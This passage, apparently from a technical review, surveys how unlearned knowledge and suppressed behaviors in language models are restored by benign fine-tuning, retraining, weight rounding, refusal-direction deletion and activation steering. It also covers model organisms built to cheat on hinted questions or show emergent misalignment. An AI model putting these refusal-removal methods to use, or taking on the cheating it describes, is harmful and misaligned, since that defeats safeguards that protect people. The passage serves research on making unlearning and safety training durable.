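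For localization, the ratio is 1.08 relative to the weak filter and 1.0 relative to the strict one. This small model needed about as much training to relearn biology as a filtered model needed to learn it for the first time, so by this standard its knowledge of biology was gone. However, the ratio can also be near 1 if a model keeps some of its knowledge but learns more slowly. Shilov and colleagues tested this possibility because localization had slightly weakened the model in general. They stopped training filtered models early, to make them equally weak, and then taught them biology. In the later stages, the localized model learned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one. Its 25-step lead may therefore reflect general weakness rather than better removal.

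The ratio cannot show what a model has kept. A model might relearn faster because it retained the facts themselves, the vocabulary of the field, or a general sense of how the field's parts fit together. Zhou's experiment with invented facts separated some of these explanations, but only because all its models had carefully matched histories. A ratio for a whole field is also an average, so a model could keep a single dangerous protocol intact while losing thousands of other facts, and the number of steps would hardly change.

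Tendencies are harder to assess, because it is unclear what the comparison model should be. Finding out whether ten examples restored or created GPT-3.5 Turbo's willingness to comply with harmful requests would require a model with the same abilities that had never been inclined to comply. A base model is unsuitable because it will continue almost any text, including a harmful answer. A model trained on text without toxic or harmful content may be no better, since O'Brien and colleagues' tests suggest that it too would be easy to fine-tune into harmful behavior.

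If so, the savings ratio for a tendency such as insulting people could be close to 1 even though restoring it takes only ten examples, because teaching it for the first time would also take about ten. The insults would then count as removed by this measure, but anyone with access to fine-tuning could still restore them with very little data and compute.

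## Restoration by harmless or unrelated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on data unrelated to the removed behavior avoids the worry that the training has taught the behavior again. Suppose someone fine-tunes the formerly insulting model on recipes, and it starts calling essay writers idiots again. The recipes contain no insults, so the model can't have learned to insult people from them.

### The argument from uninformative data

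The argument can be written out in three steps and a conclusion:

1. The fine-tuning data contain no information about the behavior.
2. The model did not show the behavior before the fine-tuning and shows it afterwards.
3. Anything a model shows after fine-tuning comes either from the fine-tuning data or from what the model already contained.
4. So the model already contained the behavior, or most of what produces it.

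The first step is doubtful because data can be free of harmful content and still be informative. Qi and colleagues wrote ten dialogues in which the assistant calls itself an absolutely obedient agent and then carries out harmless requests. The dialogues contain no toxic words, and neither OpenAI's moderation system nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. Training on these dialogues and then addressing the model as the obedient agent raised the share of answers with the highest harm grade by up to 87 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72 in Llama 2 7B chat. The dialogues contain nothing about malware or fraud, but they teach the model obedience, which safety training had restricted.

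Uninformative data are easier to find for removed facts than for removed tendencies. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from a list of other people's birthdays, but almost any collection of requests and helpful answers also demonstrates doing what the user asks.

### Ordinary instruction data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with answers, and trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of questions about images. They made one pass over each dataset. The table gives the share of harmful requests whose answers received the highest harm grade.

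| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but extra passes over the data did not always increase it. Mixing 250 examples of safe behavior into the Alpaca run on GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the final rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and mixing in 1,000 reduced it to about the same level (22.1%).

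This 2023 result matters because the people doing the fine-tuning need not want harmful answers. But it is fairly weak evidence that a disposition had survived, since fine-tuning on Alpaca may have trained the models to comply.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose facts in order to make the first step of the argument as secure as possible. They define removal using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing another. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

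I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

so that even a perfect reader of the weights could do no better than someone without them.

This quantity can't be computed for a real model, so it is estimated with an attack. The attack uses a set of facts that don't help in guessing each other, divided into five parts of 157 questions each. The model unlearns all five parts, then is retrained on four of them (628 questions) and tested on the fifth. The retraining can teach the model to stop hiding facts of this kind, but it should not teach the facts in the fifth part.

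Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned came from pretraining. They included the years of 20th-century events, facts from groups of MMLU exam subjects, and answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger first removed overlapping questions from WMDP. They looked mainly at models that lost no more than 5% accuracy on the material they were meant to retain.

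Retraining brought back at least 88% of the accuracy in all of these cases. This figure is the retrained unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four choices, a model with no knowledge left would score about 25% and still get a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 70.4%, or about 83% of the original's lead over guessing. This is a somewhat smaller recovery, but it still leads to the conclusion that most of the information was in the weights.

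Deeb and Roger checked the method with two further experiments on random birthdays for invented people. The first tested whether retraining itself reveals the answers. They retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2%, not much above guessing. The second tested whether retraining recovers facts that are still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so that the first half held the facts, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

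The attack did not always succeed. When ordinary unlearning targeted birthdays that a model had learned through fine-tuning, recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make unlearning look more effective in tests that use fine-tuned facts. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove removal because, as they point out, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others if each were hidden in a separate part of the network.

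### Related text and sentence form

The retraining questions in that study were part of what the model had unlearned. Other researchers have used text from outside the unlearned material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage, although the descriptions did not contain it.

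How much a model recovers after fine-tuning may depend little on whether the text is related to what it lost. *BLUR* (2025) found that recovery was strongest after training on closely related text and weakest after unrelated text. However, Yoon and colleagues noticed that the benchmark's sets of text differed in size, so one pass over each gave the models different amounts of training. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter. The score in this test measures overlap with the original model's answers, so part of the increase may come from the model writing normal sentences again.

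Their own main experiment used a stricter score. They took a version of Llama 2 7B chat that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors. In the test, the model had to give an author's full name from details such as the place and date of birth, and only the exact name counted. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, with their full names printed in the text. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same sentence pattern as the test.

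The second set restored far more, even though it contained none of the missing names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent (training the model to predict the forgotten text worse), the second set brought names back within a few updates, while the first set brought back none. A model can hardly guess an exact name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so this is some of the clearest evidence that unlearned information was still in the weights. The result also shows that "unrelated" data can closely resemble the forgotten data in form. Yoon and colleagues found that rewriting the forgotten questions in varied forms before unlearning greatly weakened this kind of recovery.

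### Rounding the weights

A model can also recover without any new data. Developers often store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that this can bring back unlearned knowledge. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.5300 to 0.5312 and the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. If every weight moved by 0.0012, only about 1.2% of them would round to a different value than their originals.

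Rounding cannot supply a forgotten fact, so the first step of the argument holds here. The example also suggests why unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities are the most vulnerable. They tend to make small changes, which rounding is most likely to erase.

### Reasoning data after a behavior has gone

Training can target a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies such tendencies using model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior.

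One organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt hints at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a professor gave it, the model often chooses that answer. He et al. measure the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the hint but switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, this rate was 26.1% before their training and 70.3% in the organism.

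They then suppressed the cheating in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their own method, PEARL, adds replies that begin partway through a cheating answer, so that the model also learns to recover from one.

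To test whether the suppression would last, they trained the models further on either the cheating examples that had created the organism or 6,000 ordinary examples of reasoning about mathematics and code.

| Cheating rate, GPT-OSS-20B | After suppression | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
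| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Training on harmless reasoning data roughly doubled the cheating rate for all three methods, but the absolute change is small. The test had 200 questions and counted only those the model answered correctly without a hint, so the rise after supervised fine-tuning was from about 7 questions to about 12 in each run. The models also still cheated less than the untouched GPT-OSS-20B, so the training may have restored the original model's tendency to follow hints rather than the habit that He and colleagues had planted. Training the untouched model on the same data would help distinguish these explanations.

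For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, however, training on reasoning data after supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the cheating rate (3.9% to 4.5%). GRPO alone had failed on this model, leaving it with a cheating rate of 74.8% and poor accuracy. Training on the reasoning data then cut the cheating rate to 5.2%, so harmless training can also remove a bad behavior.

The other organism was GPT-OSS-20B trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can produce emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting expired medications to someone who says they are bored. After this training, the model gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of open-ended prompts. In one run, supervised fine-tuning on safe answers reduced the rate to 3.62%, and training on reasoning data then reduced it to 0.88%. The misalignment did not meaningfully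 return with any of the methods tested.

Further training on insecure code did bring some of the misalignment back. In He and colleagues' experiments, the untouched GPT-OSS-20B, which had never had the behavior, reached 13.3% misaligned answers after 2,000 examples of insecure code. The organism suppressed by supervised fine-tuning was still at 11.4% after 12,000 examples and reached 14.8% after 18,000, so its savings ratio at a threshold of 13.3% is at least 6. The organism suppressed with PEARL after a short round of supervised fine-tuning was at only 1.7% after 18,000 examples. The suppressed models had received extra safety training that the untouched model lacked, so ratios this far above 1 don't show that the misalignment was erased.

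Emergent misalignment also weakens the argument from uninformative data. Insecure code contains no advice about medication, yet training on it led the untouched model to give bad advice that it had rarely given before. The argument implies that a disposition to give such advice was already in the model. This is true in the sense that the model had the relevant knowledge and could presumably write a villain's lines, but the same is true of almost any large model. A tendency that appears after training on unrelated data may be an old one returning or a new one formed from the model's existing knowledge. Only the first explanation is plausible when the model produces an invented author's exact name.

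### A recovery score that overstates recovery

In another 2026 experiment, a researcher took six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each of which had unlearned hazardous biology by a different method, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems unrelated to biology. The original model scores 73.2% on the biology questions in WMDP, and guessing scores 25%. In the table, NPO is a method related to DPO that trains only against unwanted replies, and ILU marks variants of other methods.

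| Unlearning method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

The biology score rose in every row, but according to the researcher, general improvement explains the rise for one of the six methods, GradDiff. That method had also reduced its model's MMLU score to chance level, and the mathematics training seems to have restored the model's general performance.

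Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems appears to have restored 92% of the accuracy lost under RMU. But the test takes whichever of the four answers the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model never has to write anything. The NPO and NPO-ILU models produced incoherent text whatever the question, so a higher score for them may mean only that the probabilities had shifted.

The researcher therefore also read the models' explanations for their answers, mainly after a different intervention that raised the same score by changing the activations. Among answers that had changed from wrong to right, the explanation supported the answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. The other explanations contradicted the answer, made no sense or were irrelevant. The researcher found a similar pattern in a smaller check after the mathematics training, but knew which model had written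 each explanation.

Even when the same two models had answered a question correctly all along, their explanations supported the answer only 60% to 63% of the time. The original Llama contradicted itself in only about 7% of cases. Damage from unlearning therefore caused much of the nonsense. A multiple-choice score can overstate how much usable knowledge has returned, but a count of good explanations can understate it, because a model may know an answer it can no longer explain.

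### Why harmless data can bring a behavior back

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and they predict different things.

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model stop refusing. The model would still have the knowledge, and fine-tuning would only weaken its tendency to withhold it. This fits Qi and colleagues' results, where safety training had added refusal, but not the results for the ILU-RMU model. The researcher found a direction in that model's activations that controlled refusal, and removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%. The biology score did not improve, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised the same model's score by 23.8 points, so it must have undone something other than refusal. The test of removing the refusal direction worked cleanly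 for only one of the six models.

Another possibility is that unlearning adds a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten material, so that undoing it for one part undoes it for the rest. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests this by splitting the material into parts A and B. The model first unlearns A while being trained to keep B, which requires an inhibitor for A alone. It then unlearns both.

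In a toy classification task, relearning B after ordinary unlearning raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, it raised accuracy on A to only 30%. A 7-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern with three parts: relearning the second part restored the third but not the first. The barrier was weaker when the attacker trained on raw text instead of multiple-choice questions. These results support the idea of a shared inhibitor, at least where the attacker retrains on part of the forgotten material. They don't establish that arithmetic problems work the same way.

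A third explanation is simply that all of a model's behaviors share the same weights, so training on one can change another. Yoon and colleagues found that training on questions with the right sentence form moved the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a reason why the movement tends to go backwards. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the words in the data and lowers the probability of whatever the model would otherwise have written. In a well-behaved model, that is mostly good behavior. They call the resulting pull the rebound force. In the simplest case it equals

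−π₊ Σ aᵢ² + π₋ Σ bᵢ²,

where π₊ and π₋ are the probabilities of a good and a bad reply, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities that a good or a bad reply continues with word i. A negative value pushes toward bad behavior. A second force, which depends on the data, can oppose it.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time and begins every refusal with the same word, while its harmful replies are spread evenly over ten opening words. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals were also spread evenly over ten words, it would be −0.08, about a tenth as strong. Fine-tuning on recipes would do little to oppose the rebound, since recipes resemble neither refusals nor harmful replies. In the full theory, though, training on one text affects another only to the extent that the model treats them as similar, so dissimilar data should also produce less rebound. Huang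 and colleagues' experiments agree with the prediction that narrow training is easier to reverse. A related idea, elasticity, concerns how the rebound force changes with model size.

No single experiment separates all of these accounts, but one comparison would narrow them down considerably. The unlearned model and a model trained without the forgotten material would receive the same harmless fine-tuning. If both improve equally, they learned something general from the data, such as how to handle the test. If only the unlearned model improves, it had kept some of the forgotten material. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) scores recovery this way for knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as vectors. For biology, the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text could serve as the models that never learned the material. Removing refusal from both models beforehand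 would also rule out reduced refusal as an explanation.

### When restoration costs nothing extra

Fine-tuning on 6,000 reasoning examples raises the cheating rate to 11%, while 2,000 cheating examples raise it to 35%. An attacker who wants the model to cheat would be unlikely to choose the reasoning examples, since they take more effort and restore less of the behavior. But a company that wants to improve the model's mathematics trains on those examples anyway, so if some cheating returns as a side effect, restoring it takes no additional effort.

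A minimum over all interventions assumes that someone is trying to restore the behavior, so it doesn't capture accidental restoration. That is a problem for policy as well as for measurement, and it can be measured by how often the behavior appears after a fixed amount of ordinary training. The developer of the insulting model saw no insults in ten thousand conversations, but that result applies only to the weights she tested, which her customers may change within a week. Before release, she could fine-tune the model on 6,000 recipes or mathematics problems and count the insults again.

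## Cost in changes to activations

Changing activations restores a behavior only while the changes continue. Someone also has to find a direction in which to change the activations.

### Adding a vector and deleting a component

Write x for the activation vector of one token at one layer, and r for a vector of length 1 pointing in a direction associated with some behavior. The two basic changes are

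- addition: x′ = x + αr
- deletion: x′ = x − (x·r)r

An addition of r to x uses a chosen strength α, while a deletion subtracts x's component along r. For example, if x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), an addition of strength 2 gives (5, 4) and a deletion gives (0, 4). Later layers compute from the changed vector, so anything that depended on the first number also changes.

Adding a direction to the activations can restore a behavior by supplying a signal that training weakened, and deleting one can restore it by removing a signal that suppresses it. Someone might bring back the insults by adding a direction for hostility or deleting one for politeness.

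In the example, x has length 5. The addition moved x by 2, or 40% of its length, and the deletion moved it by 3, or 60%. The size of a deletion depends on the input and can be tiny if x contains little of r. The length of the change is only one of several possible measures of cost.

| Cost | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Relative length | Length of the change, divided by the typical length of activations at that layer |
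| Dimensions | Number of independent directions added or deleted |
| Places | Number of layers and tokens at which the change applies |
| Data | Number of prompts or replies needed to find the directions |

The length of a change has to be measured relative to the length of the activations, because activations differ in scale from model to model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) needed a steering strength of 100 to make Gemma 2 9B refuse reliably, but only 2.5 for Llama 3 8B.

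### One direction for refusal

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones gave a direction. Deleting this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

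The intervention used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, plus 64 more for choosing among candidate directions. None of these came with a harmful answer, so the intervention could not have taught the models what to write. It is therefore better evidence of suppression than fine-tuning on harmful dialogues. It shows that the models could still answer and that refusal was preventing them from doing so, but it does not show that they had kept a tendency to comply.

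A single direction specifies both the addition and the deletion, but the deletion changes many more activation vectors. The addition changed one layer at every token, while the deletion changed two points in every layer at every token. In a model with 32 layers and a conversation of 500 tokens, the addition alters 500 vectors and the deletion alters 32,000.

Deletion worked better on some models than others. With a version of deletion built into its weights, Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78.0% of 159 harmful requests with its standard system prompt and 79.2% without it. Llama 2 70B did so for 4.4% with its standard system prompt and 62.9% without it. The cost of restoring a behavior by changing activations can therefore depend heavily on the prompt used with the change.

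### How many dimensions refusal needs

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, such as a question with missing information or a request to use a body they don't have. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, each from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Yet refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose in much the same proportion whichever direction the researchers added. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification.

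Deleting directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues deleted the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal much more broadly.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) call a behavior t-dimensionally steerable if control over it improves as the number of directions rises to t and then levels off. Control must work by both addition and deletion, and the text must remain coherent. They tried one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

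Deleting one direction was enough to remove refusal that came from safety training, which agrees with the 2024 result. Several different directions worked about equally well, so there may be no unique refusal direction even when deleting one is enough. In the tests of refusal in general contexts, an instruction told the model to refuse every request, including one to explain nuclear fission. Deleting five directions hardly affected Llama's refusals, and deleting three or more in Qwen began to make the text incoherent.

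This doesn't prove that general refusal needs more than five dimensions. Wang and colleagues found those directions by comparing finished refusals with finished helpful answers, and some other set of five might work.

### Persona vectors and the strength of a push

Directions also exist for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues (2025), whose automated method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It produces two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages. Adding the vector with a positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative α suppresses it. Attempts to delete a persona from a model build on the same vectors. The textbook also reports that other researchers have made ten such vectors, two for each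 of the "Big Five" personality traits, and combined them by addition.

The method only works on a model that can already produce the trait in some form. Finding a hostility vector in the retrained model would therefore show that the model can still represent hostility, not that it tends to be hostile.

A trait should appear abruptly as α grows, as it does with longer prompts. For example, if insults start at one in 10,000 replies and each unit of α adds 2.3 to the log odds of an insult, the rate is about 1% at α = 2, 50% at α = 4 and 99% at α = 6.

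Real models cannot follow such a curve indefinitely because strong pushes degrade the text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report that weak pushes had little effect on the models they tested and strong ones made the output incoherent. Useful strengths lie between these extremes. A plot of expression against strength therefore also needs a curve for coherence.

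### Bringing back suppressed features

Three studies from 2026 use changes in a network's activations to test whether something suppressed is still there. Two of them use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable. The sum is only approximate, so it leaves part of the vector unexplained.

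Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, worked with an image classifier. They took a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of images, fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes, and applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class. They then ran the original and the unlearned network on the same picture and changed the features specific to the forgotten class according to

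new value = u + α(o − u),

where u is the feature's value in the unlearned network and o its value in the original. If the network recognized the class again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed it. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class before and after the change at the ninth layer.

| Method | Birds | Gas pumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on random labels | 0% → 100% | 0% → 82.8% |
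| Retraining from the pretrained network, without the class | 0% → 99.6% | 0% → 84.8% |
| Resetting layers (EU-K) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Most methods gave results like the first row. The second row matters most because its network comes close to one that never had the behavior. The retrained network had never learned to sort birds into their class, yet the change to its activations restored bird classification almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues conclude that knowledge from pretraining had survived. This is plausible because pretraining can teach a network what birds look like.

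The restored accuracy could also come from copying the original network's answer. The formula copies the original network's value exactly when α is 1, but the experiments used an α of 10, so a feature that was 0 in the unlearned network and 2 in the original became 20. The original network had processed the same picture and recognized the bird, so the copied features carried the answer. Running the same test on a network pretrained without any birds would show how much of the restored accuracy came from copying. The zero in the last row doesn't prove deletion either, because the reset layers may be unable to use a feature that earlier layers still compute.

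Samanta and colleagues avoided this ambiguity because every part of their small network is visible. The single number that they reset to bring back a suppressed feature is a bias, a constant b that the network adds to a score s before it sets any negative result to zero:

output = max(0, s + b).

Suppose s is 0.5 when the feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent. If training lowers b from 0 to −0.6, s + b becomes −0.1 and −0.5. Both sums are below the cutoff, so both outputs are zero. The sums still differ, so resetting b to 0 makes the outputs differ again.

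Changing the same networks to output the absolute value of the sum makes the silent output active again, but the answer is wrong. In the example, the output is 0.1 when the feature is present and 0.5 when it is absent. In 100 such networks, this change produced a detection score of 0.159, far worse than guessing, and an average output of 0.766 for an empty input. Testing only on inputs that contain the feature could have made this look like recovery.

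Even the successful change restored detection only partly. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the networks detected the feature in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it. In networks with an extra trainable layer, resetting the bias raised the detection score only to 0.538, compared with 0.820 in the simpler networks. Changing a single number is about as small as an intervention can be, but it works only if training left the rest of the path mostly in place.

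The third study, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026), suppressed features while a language model ran, without changing its weights. It clamped selected features, or held them at fixed values, and counted only the cases in which the clamp changed the model's behavior. It then looked for a small additional change to the activations that would restore the original behavior while the clamp stayed on and the clamped features barely moved.

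| Model and behavior | Cases restored |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma, correct answers about hazardous biology | 90 of 91 |
| GPT-2 Small, working out who receives something in a sentence | 37 of 37 |
| Gemma 2B, answering harmful requests from AdvBench | 23 of 24 |
| Gemma 2B, answering harmful requests from HarmBench | 43 of 43 |

For the HarmBench requests, the push was about 5% as long as the activations it changed. Its mean and median length were both exactly 40, which suggests that the search used all the length it was allowed, so a shorter push might also have worked. In a check on six biology answers, which comes closer to finding the minimum, a push of length 2 restored none, length 5 restored four, and length 10 restored all six.

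Cui and colleagues also examined which part of the change to the activations restored the answers. In the AdvBench cases, the part that the sparse autoencoder could not explain restored 23 of 24 answers by itself. The part made up of other, unclamped features restored two. Clamping every feature that researchers can name may therefore still leave a way to restore the behavior through the part of the activations that the autoencoder does not explain.

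Only 15 of the 23 restored AdvBench answers and 19 of the 43 restored HarmBench answers resembled what the model had written before the clamp. When the clamp covered 61 features, the push ended all 64 refusals, but only eight answers resembled the originals. Ending a refusal is a low threshold because gibberish also counts as not refusing.

### Random directions and models that never had the behavior

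A model's output depends on its activations, so a large enough change to them can force almost any output. In the biology test, for example, the search looked for changes that would make the model choose the correct option on each question. Those changes could have recovered knowledge or simply supplied the answer. Telling which would require testing whether changes of the same size could also make the model choose a wrong option.

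Random pushes of equal length provide a more general control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/64 (1/√4,096). If a behavior depends on a single direction, a random push therefore has to be about 64 times as long to move the activations equally far along it. If a push of relative length 0.3 brings back the insults but random pushes of the same length leave the model polite, the direction matters. If the random pushes also produce insults, the model may just behave badly when disturbed.

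The comparison with random directions has to use the same layers, tokens and amount of searching. Someone who picks the best of 200 candidate directions should compare it with the best of 200 random ones, since a few random directions will do better than average by luck.

Random controls can also strengthen the evidence from a deletion. McKenzie and colleagues deleted 26 features that seemed to help Llama 3.3 70B correct itself, and the share of replies in which the model started over fell by a quarter. Deleting randomly chosen features did not produce a similar drop.

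A random control still does not show whether a disposition is old or new. A model that has read insults but never directed one at a user may also have a direction for hostility, and adding it might work just as well. The savings ratio can help if the search for a direction is run separately in the retrained model and the comparison model, because a direction found in one may be meaningless in the other. If adding a direction at a relative length of 0.3 is enough to produce insults in both models, the ratio is 1, and the short length is not evidence that the retrained model kept an old disposition.

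### Pushes that backfire and models that resist

Adding a vector to a model's activations can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for "sharp" directions, along which a model's behavior is most sensitive to small changes. These are the directions where the second derivative of a loss with respect to the added vector is largest in magnitude. They then steered with only the part of an ordinary steering vector that lay along these directions. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with four behaviors and three layers per model. In each of the 36 combinations, the tested part of the vector moved the model the wrong way on between 53% and 100% of inputs.

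Random directions, used as a control, moved behavior the wrong way on 60% to 86% of inputs in most combinations, so part of the reversal may come from disturbing the model at all. Directions of low curvature did much better, and in one case never moved the model the wrong way.

The refusal results are a stronger reason to be cautious about length. A standard vector meant to increase refusal instead lowered Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. When Azizi and colleagues removed the vector's sharp part, which typically made up 1% to 5% of its squared length, the rate rose to between 88% and 98%. Even at 5%, the two vectors differ by only 13 degrees in direction and 2.5% in length, so two changes of almost the same length can have opposite effects. An evaluator who tried only the first vector could badly misjudge how large a change the behavior requires.

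Some models can partly correct for a change to their activations while it is still being applied. McKenzie and colleagues asked models to explain everyday subjects and strengthened an unrelated feature at every token. When asked about probability, Llama 3.3 70B began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 trials, while four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. When no feature was strengthened, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. An instruction to notice and correct digressions raised the large model's rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

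Much of this resistance may come from the model reading its own text. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic beginning, it corrected itself more often than the steered one did. Steering that restores a behavior in the first sentence may not sustain it for a page, so any report of a restoration cost in activations should state how long the behavior has to last.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that models hardened against fine-tuning could be easy to change through their activations, though much less so under one of the two safeguards they tested. A high cost for one kind of intervention therefore can't be used as a measure of the cost of another, and models can be ranked only in a partial order.

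## How restoration cost changes with model size

A restoration cost measured on a small model helps the developer of a large one only if she knows how that cost changes with size. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so an attacker might need fewer abusive dialogues to bring the insults back. But the compute needed to train on each example grows with the number of parameters. If a model ten times as large needed half as many dialogues, the attacker would have less to write but would need five times as much compute.

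A larger model may also store unwanted knowledge more separately from its other knowledge. Its developer could then suppress the unwanted knowledge more strongly without damaging the rest, so restoring it might take more data as models grow.

### Suppression during pretraining at four sizes

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides the clearest case of restoration cost rising with model size. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. Of the subjects they wanted the models to keep, biology was the closest to medicine.

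DETER ranks web documents by medical content and drops the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the corpus's tokens are gone. Ordinary filtering stops there, but DETER also uses the most medical of the dropped documents, equal to 5% of the corpus, as negative examples. After every 50 normal training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting those documents, at five times the current learning rate. These steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

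To measure restoration, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on biomedical articles from the PubMed database. They counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered corpus. They searched for the best learning rate and schedule for each model and averaged the results of three runs.

| Millions of PubMed tokens needed | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
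| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

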